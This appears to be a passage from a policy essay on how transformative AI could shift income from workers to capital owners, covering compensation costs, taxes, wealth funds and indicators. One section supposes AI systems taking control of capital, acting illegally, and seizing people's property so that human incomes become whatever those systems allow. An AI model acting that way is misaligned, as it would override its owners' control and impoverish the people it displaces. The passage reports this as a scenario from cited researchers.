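Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the capital share considerably, but he disputes that it would reach 100 percent. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must keep earning more than savers require, however much of it there is. Trammell and Patel and their critics agree that past evidence suggests capital has not been a close substitute for labor. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found the same for the US economy.

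Albrecht adds that fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner. In Korinek and Suh's example, $100 of machines produce $50 a year and lose $10 of their value. If better models made them lose $46, owners would earn only 4 percent, and many savers would stop adding capital. Accumulation would end while people still earned part of national income. He also argues that taxing capital before that point would hurt workers by leaving them fewer machines to work with.

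These are good objections to the claim that labor's share must reach zero, but households can become poor while it is still well above zero. Albrecht considers a capital share of 60 or 70 percent possible. At 70 percent, labor's share would be 30 percent, and by the wage identity the average wage would fall unless output per worker doubled. People in occupations that AI replaces could lose much more.

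Other critics question the assumptions in these debates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that people often leave key ones unstated. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume that AI does everything while property law stays the same. He also cites farming, where machines replaced most workers and people found other valuable things to do. That precedent is weaker if machines can also do the new work.

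### Countries that own little AI capital

GDP counts everything a country produces, whoever owns the machines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, therefore subtract the income that goes to foreign owners of machines and AI services. In the extreme scenario, if foreigners financed and owned all the extra capital, GDP would rise by about a third, but residents' income would rise by only about 7 percent. In a country whose residents owned no capital, their income would rise by half a percent.

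Foreign ownership does not necessarily hurt workers. If a small country could attract unlimited capital at an unchanged return, the average wage in the extreme scenario would end up 30 percent above the no-AI path. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones in a similar way, by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive.

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation ends this process. Robot factories don't need local workers, so a large population no longer attracts investment. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Oil or land could help some countries, and American companies are already building data centers in the Gulf states to use their energy. But natural resources earn only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's.

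A country doesn't necessarily need its own AI company to share in the gains from AI. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to earn a large share of income at first. Once AI can do all essential work, they expect chips, robots and other physical capital to become the bottleneck, and their owners to receive nearly all income. A country that bought data centers and robots early might then do better than one that built a successful chatbot but owned little hardware. This depends on software being plentiful and cheap, which a few dominant AI companies could prevent by charging more.

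### When AI systems own the capital

Growiec and colleagues also consider AI systems that keep and invest their own earnings. Managers might hand over control to gain market share, or AI systems might take control themselves. The systems could acquire legal rights, act through people who sign on their behalf, or operate illegally. The effect on the income of a country's residents is the same as if foreigners owned the capital.

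If AI systems respect property rights, two economies grow side by side. People keep their machines, their jobs and roughly their old incomes, while the AI economy grows much faster. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital and increase it by 30 percent a year, while people's capital grows 2 percent a year. AI systems would own half of all capital after about 19 years. World output would be growing explosively by then, yet households would be no richer than if AI had never existed. Inequality among people could even decline. People could keep up with the AI economy only if they were able to buy shares in it and saved enough.

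This arrangement is fragile because both economies need energy, land and minerals from the same finite planet. The faster-growing economy would bid up the prices of these resources, leaving households that own none of them worse off. Growiec and colleagues also warn that sufficiently capable AI systems might stop respecting property rights and take the capital people own. Human incomes would then be whatever those systems allowed, possibly zero, even for people who had owned shares.

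## Adding the political response

As long as people and their governments control the capital, taxes and transfers can change who receives the income it earns. The model behind the extreme scenario includes no redistribution to the workers who lose out, but its results show how much a government would have to transfer to protect them.

### How much compensation would cost

In the extreme scenario, the total pay of cognitive workers in 2030 is 31 percent below the no-AI path, because fewer of them have jobs and those jobs pay less. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up the whole loss. The United States spends roughly that much on its public pension (Social Security) and its health insurance for older people (Medicare) combined.

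They also worked out the cost in their so-so case, where automation raises output much less and capital is scarce. In that case, the transfer would equal 84 percent of the gain in GDP. The table compares the two cases, and its last three rows follow from their results by arithmetic.

| | Extreme scenario | So-so case |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in GDP, as % of no-AI GDP | 32.4 | 7.2 |
| Cognitive workers' loss, as % of no-AI GDP | 11.6 | 6.0 |
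| Loss relative to the GDP gain | 36% | 84% |
| Everyone else's gain before compensation, as % of no-AI GDP | 44.0 | 13.2 |
| Share of that gain needed for compensation | 26% | 46% |
| Everyone else's income after compensation, relative to no-AI path | +52% | +12% |

Compensation would take a much smaller share of everyone else's gain than the 84 percent figure suggests, because GDP already counts the workers' loss. In the so-so case, everyone else gains 13.2 and cognitive workers lose 6.0, for a net gain of 7.2. After paying 6.0 in compensation, everyone else still keeps 7.2. For the same reason, Korinek and colleagues are too cautious when they put the rest of the economy "more than 20 percent ahead" after compensation in the extreme scenario. By their own figures, it would be about 52 percent ahead.

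Compensation is still much harder to agree on in the so-so case, although the technology is weaker. The winners would have to hand over almost half of their gains from AI, compared with about a quarter in the extreme scenario. There would also be fewer winners to share the cost. In the extreme scenario, the total pay of electricians, cooks and other workers outside the cognitive occupations rises by about half, so they could contribute. In the so-so case it rises about 8 percent, which leaves most of the cost to the owners of capital.

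Taxes also waste some output, because people change what they do to avoid them. If each dollar raised cost the economy 30 cents, compensation would use up 11 percent of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario and 25 percent in the so-so case. The so-so case might not look like an emergency, because GDP would grow about 4 percent a year, which most governments would welcome.

#### What growth does to the budget by itself

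Faster growth improves public finances, but mostly because public spending grows more slowly than the economy. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, suppose that AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth for thirty years and that everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP ends up 16 percent higher, and federal debt, which official projections show rising from 101 to 175 percent of GDP, ends up 39 percentage points lower than projected.

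Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher revenue, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security benefits, for example, rise with prices, not wages, after people retire. If Congress did nothing, the safety net would therefore shrink relative to incomes. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would do nothing, since lawmakers have kept most kinds of revenue and spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. Part of the improvement may therefore not happen.

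Unequal growth would help the budget less. Payroll taxes, which pay for Social Security and part of Medicare, depend on wages. In the extreme scenario total pay hardly changes, so those taxes would raise about as much as they would have without AI, even though the economy would be a third larger. Most new revenue would have to come from taxes on capital, spending or AI.

### What each instrument does

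Two Google DeepMind papers, both called *Economic Policy for AGI*, review policy options. Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies by their effect on people's welfare, their effect on people's agency and democratic power, their feasibility, and their robustness across scenarios. The other paper covers twenty-four policies and disruptions ranging from mild to an economy with no paid work. Its researchers ranked the policies using an automated method with several agents, so the ranking is a structured judgment and not evidence from real programs. They recommend a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, as the choice governments would least regret.

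A government has to choose policies before it knows how far automation will go, so it matters whether they hold up across scenarios. Many policies that work well in a mild disruption stop working in a severe one. The table compares the main policies.

| Instrument | Household spending | Saving and investment | What recipients depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Rises if savers pay the tax | Depends on the tax that funds them | Each year's budget |
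| Wage insurance | Steadier for people who find new jobs | Little effect | A temporary program and a new job |
| Tax on capital | Rises if the revenue goes to people who spend it | Falls, especially when capital supply is elastic | Lawmakers, and capital staying in the country |
| Tax on AI use | Same as for a capital tax | Falls for AI that saves little | Lawmakers, and AI software keeping its share of income |
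| Citizen wealth fund | Rises as dividends grow | Rises if people would have spent the money | Lawmakers who set the dividend |
| Basic capital | Rises as dividends grow | Rises if people can't sell their shares | Property and company law |

#### Taxes on capital and on AI

Workers pay part of any tax on capital. Suppose a government takes 10 percent of the rent that machines earn and gives it all to workers. Capital earns 40 percent of income and labor 60, so the payment is worth about 6.7 percent of wages. But investors build fewer machines, firms pay more to rent the ones that exist, and wages fall. The approximate equations of Korinek and colleagues' model give these results:

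| Capital supply elasticity | Change in wages | Payment, as % of wages | Net gain for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scarce) | −3.6% | +6.7% | +3.0% |
| 3 (baseline) | −5.2% | +6.7% | +1.4% |
| 6 (long run) | −5.9% | +6.7% | +0.8% |
| Infinite | −6.7% | +6.7% | 0 |

If the supply of capital is unlimited, workers finance the whole payment through lower wages, as Albrecht warns. If capital is scarce, as in the so-so case, investment responds so little that workers keep almost half of the payment. A capital tax therefore does the least damage where compensation is hardest to agree on. This advantage shrinks over the decades as the supply of capital becomes more responsive.

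Owners can also move capital abroad. Growiec and colleagues expect that without international cooperation, tax havens and creative accounting would let technology companies avoid much of the tax. One proposal they review would base each company's contribution on its domestic sales, which are harder to move.

A token tax is a tax on the use of generative AI, which AI companies measure in small units of text called tokens. Growiec and colleagues think it could at first reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. But they expect software's share of income to eventually shrink as chips and robots become the bottleneck, and the tax would then raise almost no revenue. AI companies might also avoid it by manipulating their prices.

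A tax on AI use has the advantage that it mainly discourages automation that displaces workers for a small saving. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $95 when AI does it, and the tax is $6. The firm goes back to the person, and the economy loses only $5. If AI can do the task for $45, as in the extreme scenario, the firm pays the tax and keeps using AI. Unfortunately, the tax also falls on AI that helps people, such as software that drafts a nurse's discharge instructions.

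#### Cash, unemployment benefits and wage insurance

Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is simple to run but poorly suited to uneven losses. Nine percent of GDP in the extreme scenario is about $4 trillion, or just under $15,000 for each of roughly 270 million American adults. For a worker earning $80,000, that would more than cover the $9,200 lost to an 11.5 percent pay cut, but it would replace less than a fifth of their income if they lost the job.

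The payment would also have to grow with the economy. If GDP grew 30 percent a year, a fixed payment that started at 9 percent of GDP would fall to about 0.65 percent after ten years. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking the payment to capital income, and expect the owners of capital to lobby for a formula that raises it more slowly.

Under a negative income tax, the government pays people with low earnings and reduces the payment as they earn more. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a reduction of 50 cents per dollar earned, someone with no earnings gets $20,000, someone earning $20,000 gets $10,000, and the payment ends at $40,000. Most of the money reaches people who have lost their jobs, so the policy costs much less than paying everyone $20,000. Spending would also rise automatically as layoffs spread, which helps explain the policy's appeal when nobody knows how bad the disruption will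 be. But someone who lost an $80,000 job and had no other earnings would get only a quarter of their old salary.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that experiments with cash payments generally find better well-being and limited effects on work, although critics worry that people will stop working. In a three-year American trial that paid low-income adults $1,000 a month, recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group. That reduction matters while the economy needs their work, but much less if machines can do it.

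Unemployment insurance already exists, so a government could expand it quickly. In most US states, regular benefits last up to 26 weeks. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and the median answer implied that a worker displaced by AI in 2030 would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months in normal times. If that is right, regular benefits would run out about two months before such a worker found a job.

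Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay. The United States tried it for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, covering half the difference up to $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers in Virginia just above and below the age cutoff and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years.

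It would help much less in the extreme scenario, where the largest group of losers can't find a job. With flexible wages, most cognitive workers would keep their jobs at roughly 40 percent lower pay, so a program for people who change jobs wouldn't help them either.

#### Owning the capital

Instead of taxing capital income every year, a government can acquire some of the capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control they give citizens. Under a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and receives dividends wherever a company moves. With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, possibly with limits on selling them.

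At a net return of 8.3 percent, a fund that covered the 9 percent transfer in the extreme scenario would need about $47 trillion, or roughly a quarter of all the capital in the country. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where capital earns 40 percent, about a ninth of the capital would be enough. A government would pay less if it bought assets early, before soaring profits raised their prices. But borrowing to buy shares would expose taxpayers to losses if AI profits fell short of expectations.

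Alaska provides the longest-running evidence. The state has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since the late 1970s and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in employment, although more people worked part-time. They suggest that residents' extra spending created jobs that offset any reduction in work.

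But the fund also shows how much recipients depend on politicians. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the legislature could decide its size each year. By 2025 the fund held roughly $80 billion, more than $100,000 per resident, and the dividend was $1,000. Most of the money the state withdraws from the fund now pays for public services. Residents benefit from those too, but a family that relied on the dividend to replace a salary would risk losing income in every budget dispute.

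Individually owned shares would be harder for a government to cut. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate them, because ownership would otherwise soon become concentrated again. That restriction adds to national saving, but it keeps a laid-off worker from selling shares to pay the rent. Trammell and Ho give three reasons not to simply give people cash and let them buy shares: people may save too little, concentrated ownership could threaten everyone's freedom, and a large fund may invest more cheaply and have access to private companies that small savers can't invest in.

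#### Changing what happens before taxes

A government can also try to reduce workers' losses by steering technology toward uses that raise the pay of the lowest earners. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, cites his work on this with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. They find that steering is a useful addition whenever redistribution is costly, but that it becomes less effective as labor's role in the economy declines. Steering therefore suits the so-so case much better than full automation.

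Making capital easier to build has a similar effect, because the average wage is higher when capital is plentiful. Permitting reform, one of nine categories of policy ideas that Anthropic has published, could help by speeding up the construction of power plants and data centers. But it would also speed up automation and do little for office workers who lose their jobs. As an AI developer, Anthropic would benefit directly from the reform.

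### Whether governments would act

Governments have often let workers bear the losses from economic change for long periods. Britain's early industrial decades are the best-documented example. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. By the wage identity, labor's share fell by about a quarter. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent, which recovered more than half of the lost share. Another historian, Gregory Clark, finds that wage gains came earlier, so the length of the lag is disputed.

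Allen attributes both the lag and its end to capital. New machinery increased the demand for capital, profits rose, and the owners of capital, who did most of the saving, gradually invested enough for wages to catch up. The same mechanism makes capital supply so important in Korinek and colleagues' model, but in Allen's account wages took sixty years to catch up.

Politics did little to shorten the lag. Parliament made poor relief harsher in 1834, and most working men couldn't vote until 1867 or later. Parliament did limit factory hours for women and children, and cheaper imported grain lowered the price of bread after 1846, but a national old-age pension came only in 1908. Britain's experience suggests that wages can recover without much redistribution when capital is scarce and workers are still needed. Under full automation, more capital doesn't make workers scarce, so there would be no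 reason to expect wages to catch up.

The China trade shock is more recent. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and others attribute about two million lost American jobs to the rapid growth of Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s. For every $1,000 of additional Chinese imports per worker, household wage income in the affected areas fell by about $549 per working-age adult, and government transfers rose by about $58 per resident. The country gained from cheaper goods, but very little of the gain reached the places that lost. The federal program that retrained displaced workers and paid for wage insurance stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

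In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by more than 20 million, about ten times the number of jobs lost to the China shock. Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers on the scale needed have never been used to respond to technological change.

Large transfers do have a precedent in the response to the pandemic. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief package worth about a tenth of a year's GDP within weeks, including an extra $600 a week for unemployed people. By the government's broader measure of poverty, which counts benefits, 7.8 percent of Americans were poor in 2021. After most of the aid ended, the rate rose to 12.4 percent in 2022. So the government can deliver large transfers, and they reduce poverty, but Congress borrowed the money and treated the program as temporary. Compensation for automation would have to continue for years and take money from identifiable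 winners.

The speed of job losses may decide which precedent applies. Dynan and colleagues expect faster losses to create more public pressure for a response. If office jobs disappear gradually, through fewer openings for young people, each year's losses may look too small to justify a new program. The China shock hit a limited number of manufacturing towns, while cognitive workers live everywhere and make up about six in ten workers, so they would be a much larger group of voters.

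### Whether states still serve people they do not need

Votes may matter less if governments stop depending on their citizens. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* describes the present arrangement as a bargain in which people contribute work and taxes in exchange for protection and economic security. AGI undermines this bargain because the state could collect its revenue from a few companies that employ almost nobody.

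Trammell and Ho describe the argument in more detail. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because elites needed educated, healthy workers. Literacy and city life also helped workers organize, and a strike could stop production. If robots do the work, strikes would no longer stop production, and political rights that depended on the threat of strikes could disappear. A basic income would then last only as long as the people in charge chose to pay it.

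They reply that rich countries already make large payments to people whose work isn't considered valuable, including disabled, destitute and elderly people. Rich citizens pay their taxes partly because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes cheating. Nothing in principle prevents this arrangement from continuing when most people don't work.

But that evidence comes from countries where most voters have jobs and nearly everyone expects to grow old and need a pension. It doesn't show what would happen if the recipients had never worked and never would. Oil-rich states are another comparison, since their governments can fund themselves from resource income. Kuwait and Qatar provide generously for their citizens but give them little political power, and the political scientist Michael Ross has found that since about 1980 dictatorships with a lot of oil have been much less likely to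 become democracies than those without. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has kept both its democracy and its welfare state. These cases suggest that governments can keep supporting their citizens without depending on workers, but that citizens find it hard to win power once the government has an independent income.

Workers wouldn't lose their bargaining power all at once. During partial automation, people in bottleneck jobs can stop more output by striking than before. In the extreme scenario, though, the electricians who could shut down a data center have seen their pay rise by a third and might have to help pay to compensate laid-off office workers, so they have little reason to strike on those workers' behalf.

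Anyone worried about the long run would therefore want to secure ownership or legal rights while workers still have influence. Trammell and Ho's extreme version of this idea is a "kill switch" that would let each citizen shut down some machinery, as workers do today when they strike. They acknowledge that a badly implemented switch would be extremely dangerous for critical infrastructure, and they offer it mainly to illustrate what direct control over capital could mean. The opposite extreme is to rely on the generosity of the rich, which they say nobody proposes.

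### American proposals in late 2026

Economists have become more willing to call for action, though they haven't agreed on what to do. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement organized by Stanford University's digital economy lab, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The signatories wrote that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution, and much faster, and could bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards.

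The signatories asked leaders to build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people. Their statement contains no tax, transfer or ownership plan, and its emphasis on steering fits an economy in which labor still matters. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research who signed it, added in his own statement that leaving the outcome to market forces risked "leaving most citizens behind".

In November, Democrats won control of Congress, partly by campaigning on the cost of living. They take over in January 2027, when any bill the outgoing Congress hasn't passed will lapse and need a new sponsor. President Trump can veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a large tax on capital is unlikely to become law before 2029. Smaller measures with support in both parties are more likely to pass.

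In November 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI. The previous month, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had gone much further, proposing a robot tax, a 32-hour work week without loss of pay and a share of large companies' stock for their workers.

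Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures for different levels of disruption. It begins with training grants, occupational licensing reform, wage insurance and incentives for firms that keep and retrain their staff. For a more severe disruption, the company's priority is expanded unemployment insurance, with extra help for the hardest-hit sectors and for basic needs. It also suggests that, if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, governments consider the pace at which firms adopt it. The order makes sense, since retraining is of little use when there are few jobs to train for. But each step needs a new law, and Congress may not agree on one until the disruption has become too severe for that step.

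Opponents of basic income have already responded to the new political situation. In November 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a commentary titled *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity*. The dependence objection is strongest against payments that discourage work while the economy still needs it. Giving people ownership of capital is less open to this objection, and a modest version of basic capital has already become law under a Republican government.

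In 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, known as Trump accounts, with a $1,000 federal deposit for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic notes that the accounts can hold only index funds, not a stake in AI companies. At the extreme scenario's 8.3 percent return, the deposit would grow to about $4,200 after 18 years, or a few weeks' pay on an $80,000 salary. At the fully automated economy's 40 percent return, it would exceed $400,000 if the funds earned as much as capital in general. The accounts would not help adults who lose their jobs during those 18 years.

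## Choosing indicators that separate the two paths

To help those adults in time, a government would need early evidence of whether AI is making most households richer or poorer, which many popular statistics can't provide. AI takes over a great deal of work on the path of broad gains and may take over just as much on the path of impoverishment, but most households' real incomes rise on the first path and fall on the second. An indicator helps tell the paths apart only if it would probably take different values on each.

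Probability theory makes this test exact. When a new figure comes out, an analyst should update the odds of impoverishment like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the figure on the path of impoverishment ÷ chance of the figure on the path of broad gains)

Suppose an analyst considers the two paths equally likely, and then the labor share falls. If it had a 90 percent chance of falling on the path of impoverishment and an 80 percent chance on the path of broad gains, the probability of impoverishment rises only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose total real pay falls instead, and that this had an 80 percent chance of happening on the path of impoverishment and a 10 percent chance on the path of broad gains. The probability of impoverishment then rises from 50 to 89 percent.

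### Why the popular statistics show only speed

Faster productivity growth, wider AI use and a falling labor share would occur on both paths. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP rises and the labor share falls whether capital is scarce or plentiful, but the average wage can end up 9 percent below the no-AI path or 30 percent above it. The labor share falls to 41 percent when capital is scarce and 49 percent when it is plentiful, but an analyst would need to know how much work AI had taken over to use that difference.

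The same model's break-even formula shows why AI use is a poor guide to whether the average wage will rise or fall. The capital supply elasticity at which the average wage stops falling depends on the share of AI use that is automation, the number of new tasks and the saving per task. It doesn't depend on how many tasks AI can affect or how widely people use it. To a first approximation, wider use makes a wage gain or loss bigger but doesn't change which one occurs.

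Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, so improvements in AI don't show which path we are on either.

Productivity figures are also hard to interpret because output per hour can rise for reasons unrelated to technology. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent US increase looks more like the result of firms letting go of workers they had kept on since 2020 and 2021 than of new technology. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its baseline for the first time. If CSIS is right, the government may have less money for transfers than it expects.

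### One indicator for each hinge variable

The table lists eight indicators that should differ between the paths. The publication lags are the usual ones for US data.

| Indicator | Broad gains | Impoverishment | Publication lag | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total real labor income per adult, and the median wage | Both rise | Total falls, whatever the median does | About a month; three weeks after each quarter for the median | Changes in who has a job |
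| Return on capital against growth in the capital stock | Return rises a little, stock grows fast | Return jumps, stock grows slowly | Two to three months for profits; about nine months after year-end for the stock | Monopoly profits |
| Re-employment time and pay of displaced workers | About three months, small pay loss | Eight months or more, or a large pay loss | A week after each month for time; up to two years for pay | Recessions |
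| New kinds of work | At least one new task for every two automated | Few or none | Years | New titles for old work |
| Real spending of the lower half of households | Rises | Falls once savings run out | About nine months after year-end | Borrowing |
| Prices of essentials relative to typical pay | Steady or falling | Rising | About two weeks | Energy shocks |
| Investments owned by the lower half | Grow enough to offset lost pay | Stay small | About three months | Share prices |
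| Transfers as a share of GDP | Rise about as much as displaced workers' pay falls | Rise much less | About a month | Recessions and aging |

The first four indicators concern pay. Falling pay makes a household poorer only if investments and transfers don't make up for the loss, so an analyst needs the last four as well.

**Labor income.** In the reruns of the extreme scenario, total labor income (the labor share times GDP) is about 17 percent below the no-AI path when the capital supply elasticity is 1, and about 17 percent above it when the supply is unlimited. Few other statistics differ so clearly between the two cases. But a small group of very well-paid AI engineers could push up the total while most workers lost ground, so the median wage is also needed. The median covers only people with jobs, however. In the spring of 2020, US median weekly earnings were about 10 percent higher than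 a year earlier, largely because low-paid workers had lost their jobs. Conversely, if AI displaced well-paid office workers, the median could fall without anyone taking a pay cut.

**Capital.** An analyst can estimate the elasticity of capital supply by comparing growth in the capital stock with growth in its rental price. In the extreme scenario, both rise by about 33 percent when the elasticity is 1. In the baseline, rent rises 16 percent and the stock 56 percent, and with an elasticity of 6, rent rises 9 percent and the stock 67 percent. Workers break even at an elasticity of about 2, so the average wage is at risk of falling if each 1 percent rise in rent brings less than about 2 percent more capital.

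Nobody can observe the no-AI path, so the comparison has to use the pre-AI trend. National accounts also count an AI company's monopoly profits as income from capital, which would make capital look scarcer than it is. Higher markups can also lower real wages, so the warning could still be right, but the remedy would be more competition instead of more data centers.

Falling demand for office work can cause unemployment or pay cuts, depending on how rigid wages are, so unemployment or pay figures could look reassuring on their own. The first pay cuts would probably appear in new jobs, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff.

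Recessions also make it harder to find work, but they usually hit manual workers hardest. In the model's normal times, 2.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, compared with 5.4 percent of other workers. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers have the higher rate. If office workers had a higher unemployment rate than builders and cooks, a recession would be an unlikely explanation.

**New work.** The number of new tasks has a large effect on the elasticity that workers need. With the other values from the substantial scenario, the approximate formula gives a break-even elasticity of 2.0 if AI creates no new tasks for people, and 0.6 if it creates one for every two it automates. This is the hardest indicator to measure. David Autor and colleagues counted new job titles in census records and found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist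 in 1940, but that method takes decades. Job advertisements show changes sooner, but employers can add "AI" to the title of an old job. The ratio of new tasks to automated tasks matters more than the number of new tasks, because even a real increase in new work would be bad news if automation were growing faster.

Total consumer spending can rise while the lower half of households cut back, because the rich do so much of the spending. Households that lose income can also keep spending for a while by borrowing or using their savings, so missed loan payments are a useful early check. Spending can also understate living standards, because people who use AI at home for legal or medical questions gain something that GDP mostly doesn't count.

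For essentials, the hours a typical worker must work to pay for rent, care and electricity are a more useful indicator than prices alone. Rents on new leases give an earlier reading than the official rent index, which lags them by about a year.

**Ownership and transfers.** The wealth share of the richest tenth doesn't separate the two paths, because the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect both that share and the median household's income to rise if AI advances rapidly. The dollar value of what the lower half owns is more informative, since it shows how much lost pay their investments could replace. Rising stock prices can inflate this figure, so it helps to follow dividends and interest too.

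Transfers as a share of GDP can also be misleading, because the share falls when the economy grows faster than benefits, even if each recipient's real payment stays the same. In a recession, the share rises without any new help for displaced workers. Comparing the increase in payments to working-age households with the pay they have lost avoids both problems.

### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

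William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, devised the best-known tests of whether growth is about to explode. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used "singularity" to mean a point after which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth rise rapidly. He proposed six signs:

1. Capital and labor become substitutes, with an elasticity above one.
2. Productivity growth speeds up.
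3. The capital share rises.
4. Capital grows faster than output, and the gap widens at an increasing rate.
5. Computers, software and other information technology make up a growing share of all capital.
6. Official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth.

He concluded at the time that the singularity was not near. His tests are about growth, so they can't show whether most people gain from it, and all six signs could appear on either path.

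Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the second, third and fifth tests every month as part of a set of twelve indicators. It leaves out the first and sixth because they are hard to measure, and the fourth because it could point either way. The ratio of capital to output may rise at first, because companies may build data centers long before they raise output much. Later, if machines can run the economy and keep improving, each machine produces more and the ratio falls. In the fully automated economy where output is A × K + B × L, the capital stock is eventually worth 1/A years of output. This falls from two years to one if the yearly output of a $100 machine rises from $50 to $100.

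The lab added output growth, labor productivity, real interest rates and energy use. It also tracks the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier. At 100 percent, machines would be making the product and everything used to make it, without paid labor. A rising share in electronics would be early evidence of the loop that explosive growth requires, in which machines build more machines.

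To grade each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data through 2019. They then simulate how the indicator might have moved after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. A reading at or below the 20th counts as contradictory evidence.

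The researchers chose to count persistent trends as evidence, so the capital share earned a "strong" grade in July 2026 for continuing a rise that began well before generative AI. Such a grade doesn't show that AI caused the trend. If nothing had changed, about a fifth of the readings, or two or three of the twelve, would still reach the 80th percentile by chance.

### Real interest rates as an early signal

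Output figures describe the past, but bond prices depend on what investors expect. If investors expected explosive growth in the 2030s, the interest rate on a 30-year government bond should change now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it should rise. In standard theory, the real interest rate is roughly

real rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction − allowance for uncertainty

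γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, so people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. With impatience at 1 percent, γ at 1 and the other terms at zero, raising expected growth from 2 to 30 percent raises the interest rate from 3 to 31 percent. People who expect to die in a catastrophe also save less, which raises the rate.

In the essay that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. On a March 2026 podcast, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

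#### What bond markets do when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for about six weeks. This suggests the theory is incomplete, because it predicts that good news about AI should raise long-term rates.

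One study used the forecasting website Metaculus to tell good news from bad. The median date Metaculus users forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the date moved earlier.

To check that this wasn't chance, they measured yields around randomly chosen dates within each year, repeating the draw 5,000 times. After correcting for testing many bonds, movements as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time within 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13 percent of the time within 30. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so many of the longer windows overlap. The evidence that yields react to AI news is therefore fairly good over a few weeks and weak beyond that.

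By the formula above, lower yields mean investors expect slower growth or a smaller risk of catastrophe. With γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI to lower expected growth, and economists have proposed several other explanations for the lower yields.

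#### Why good news could lower rates

AI may shift wealth to shareholders. The people who set the price of safe bonds would then expect to become poorer even as the economy boomed, and would save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper that models this. In its baseline, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. In this model, a low interest rate can occur alongside very fast growth and very unequal gains.

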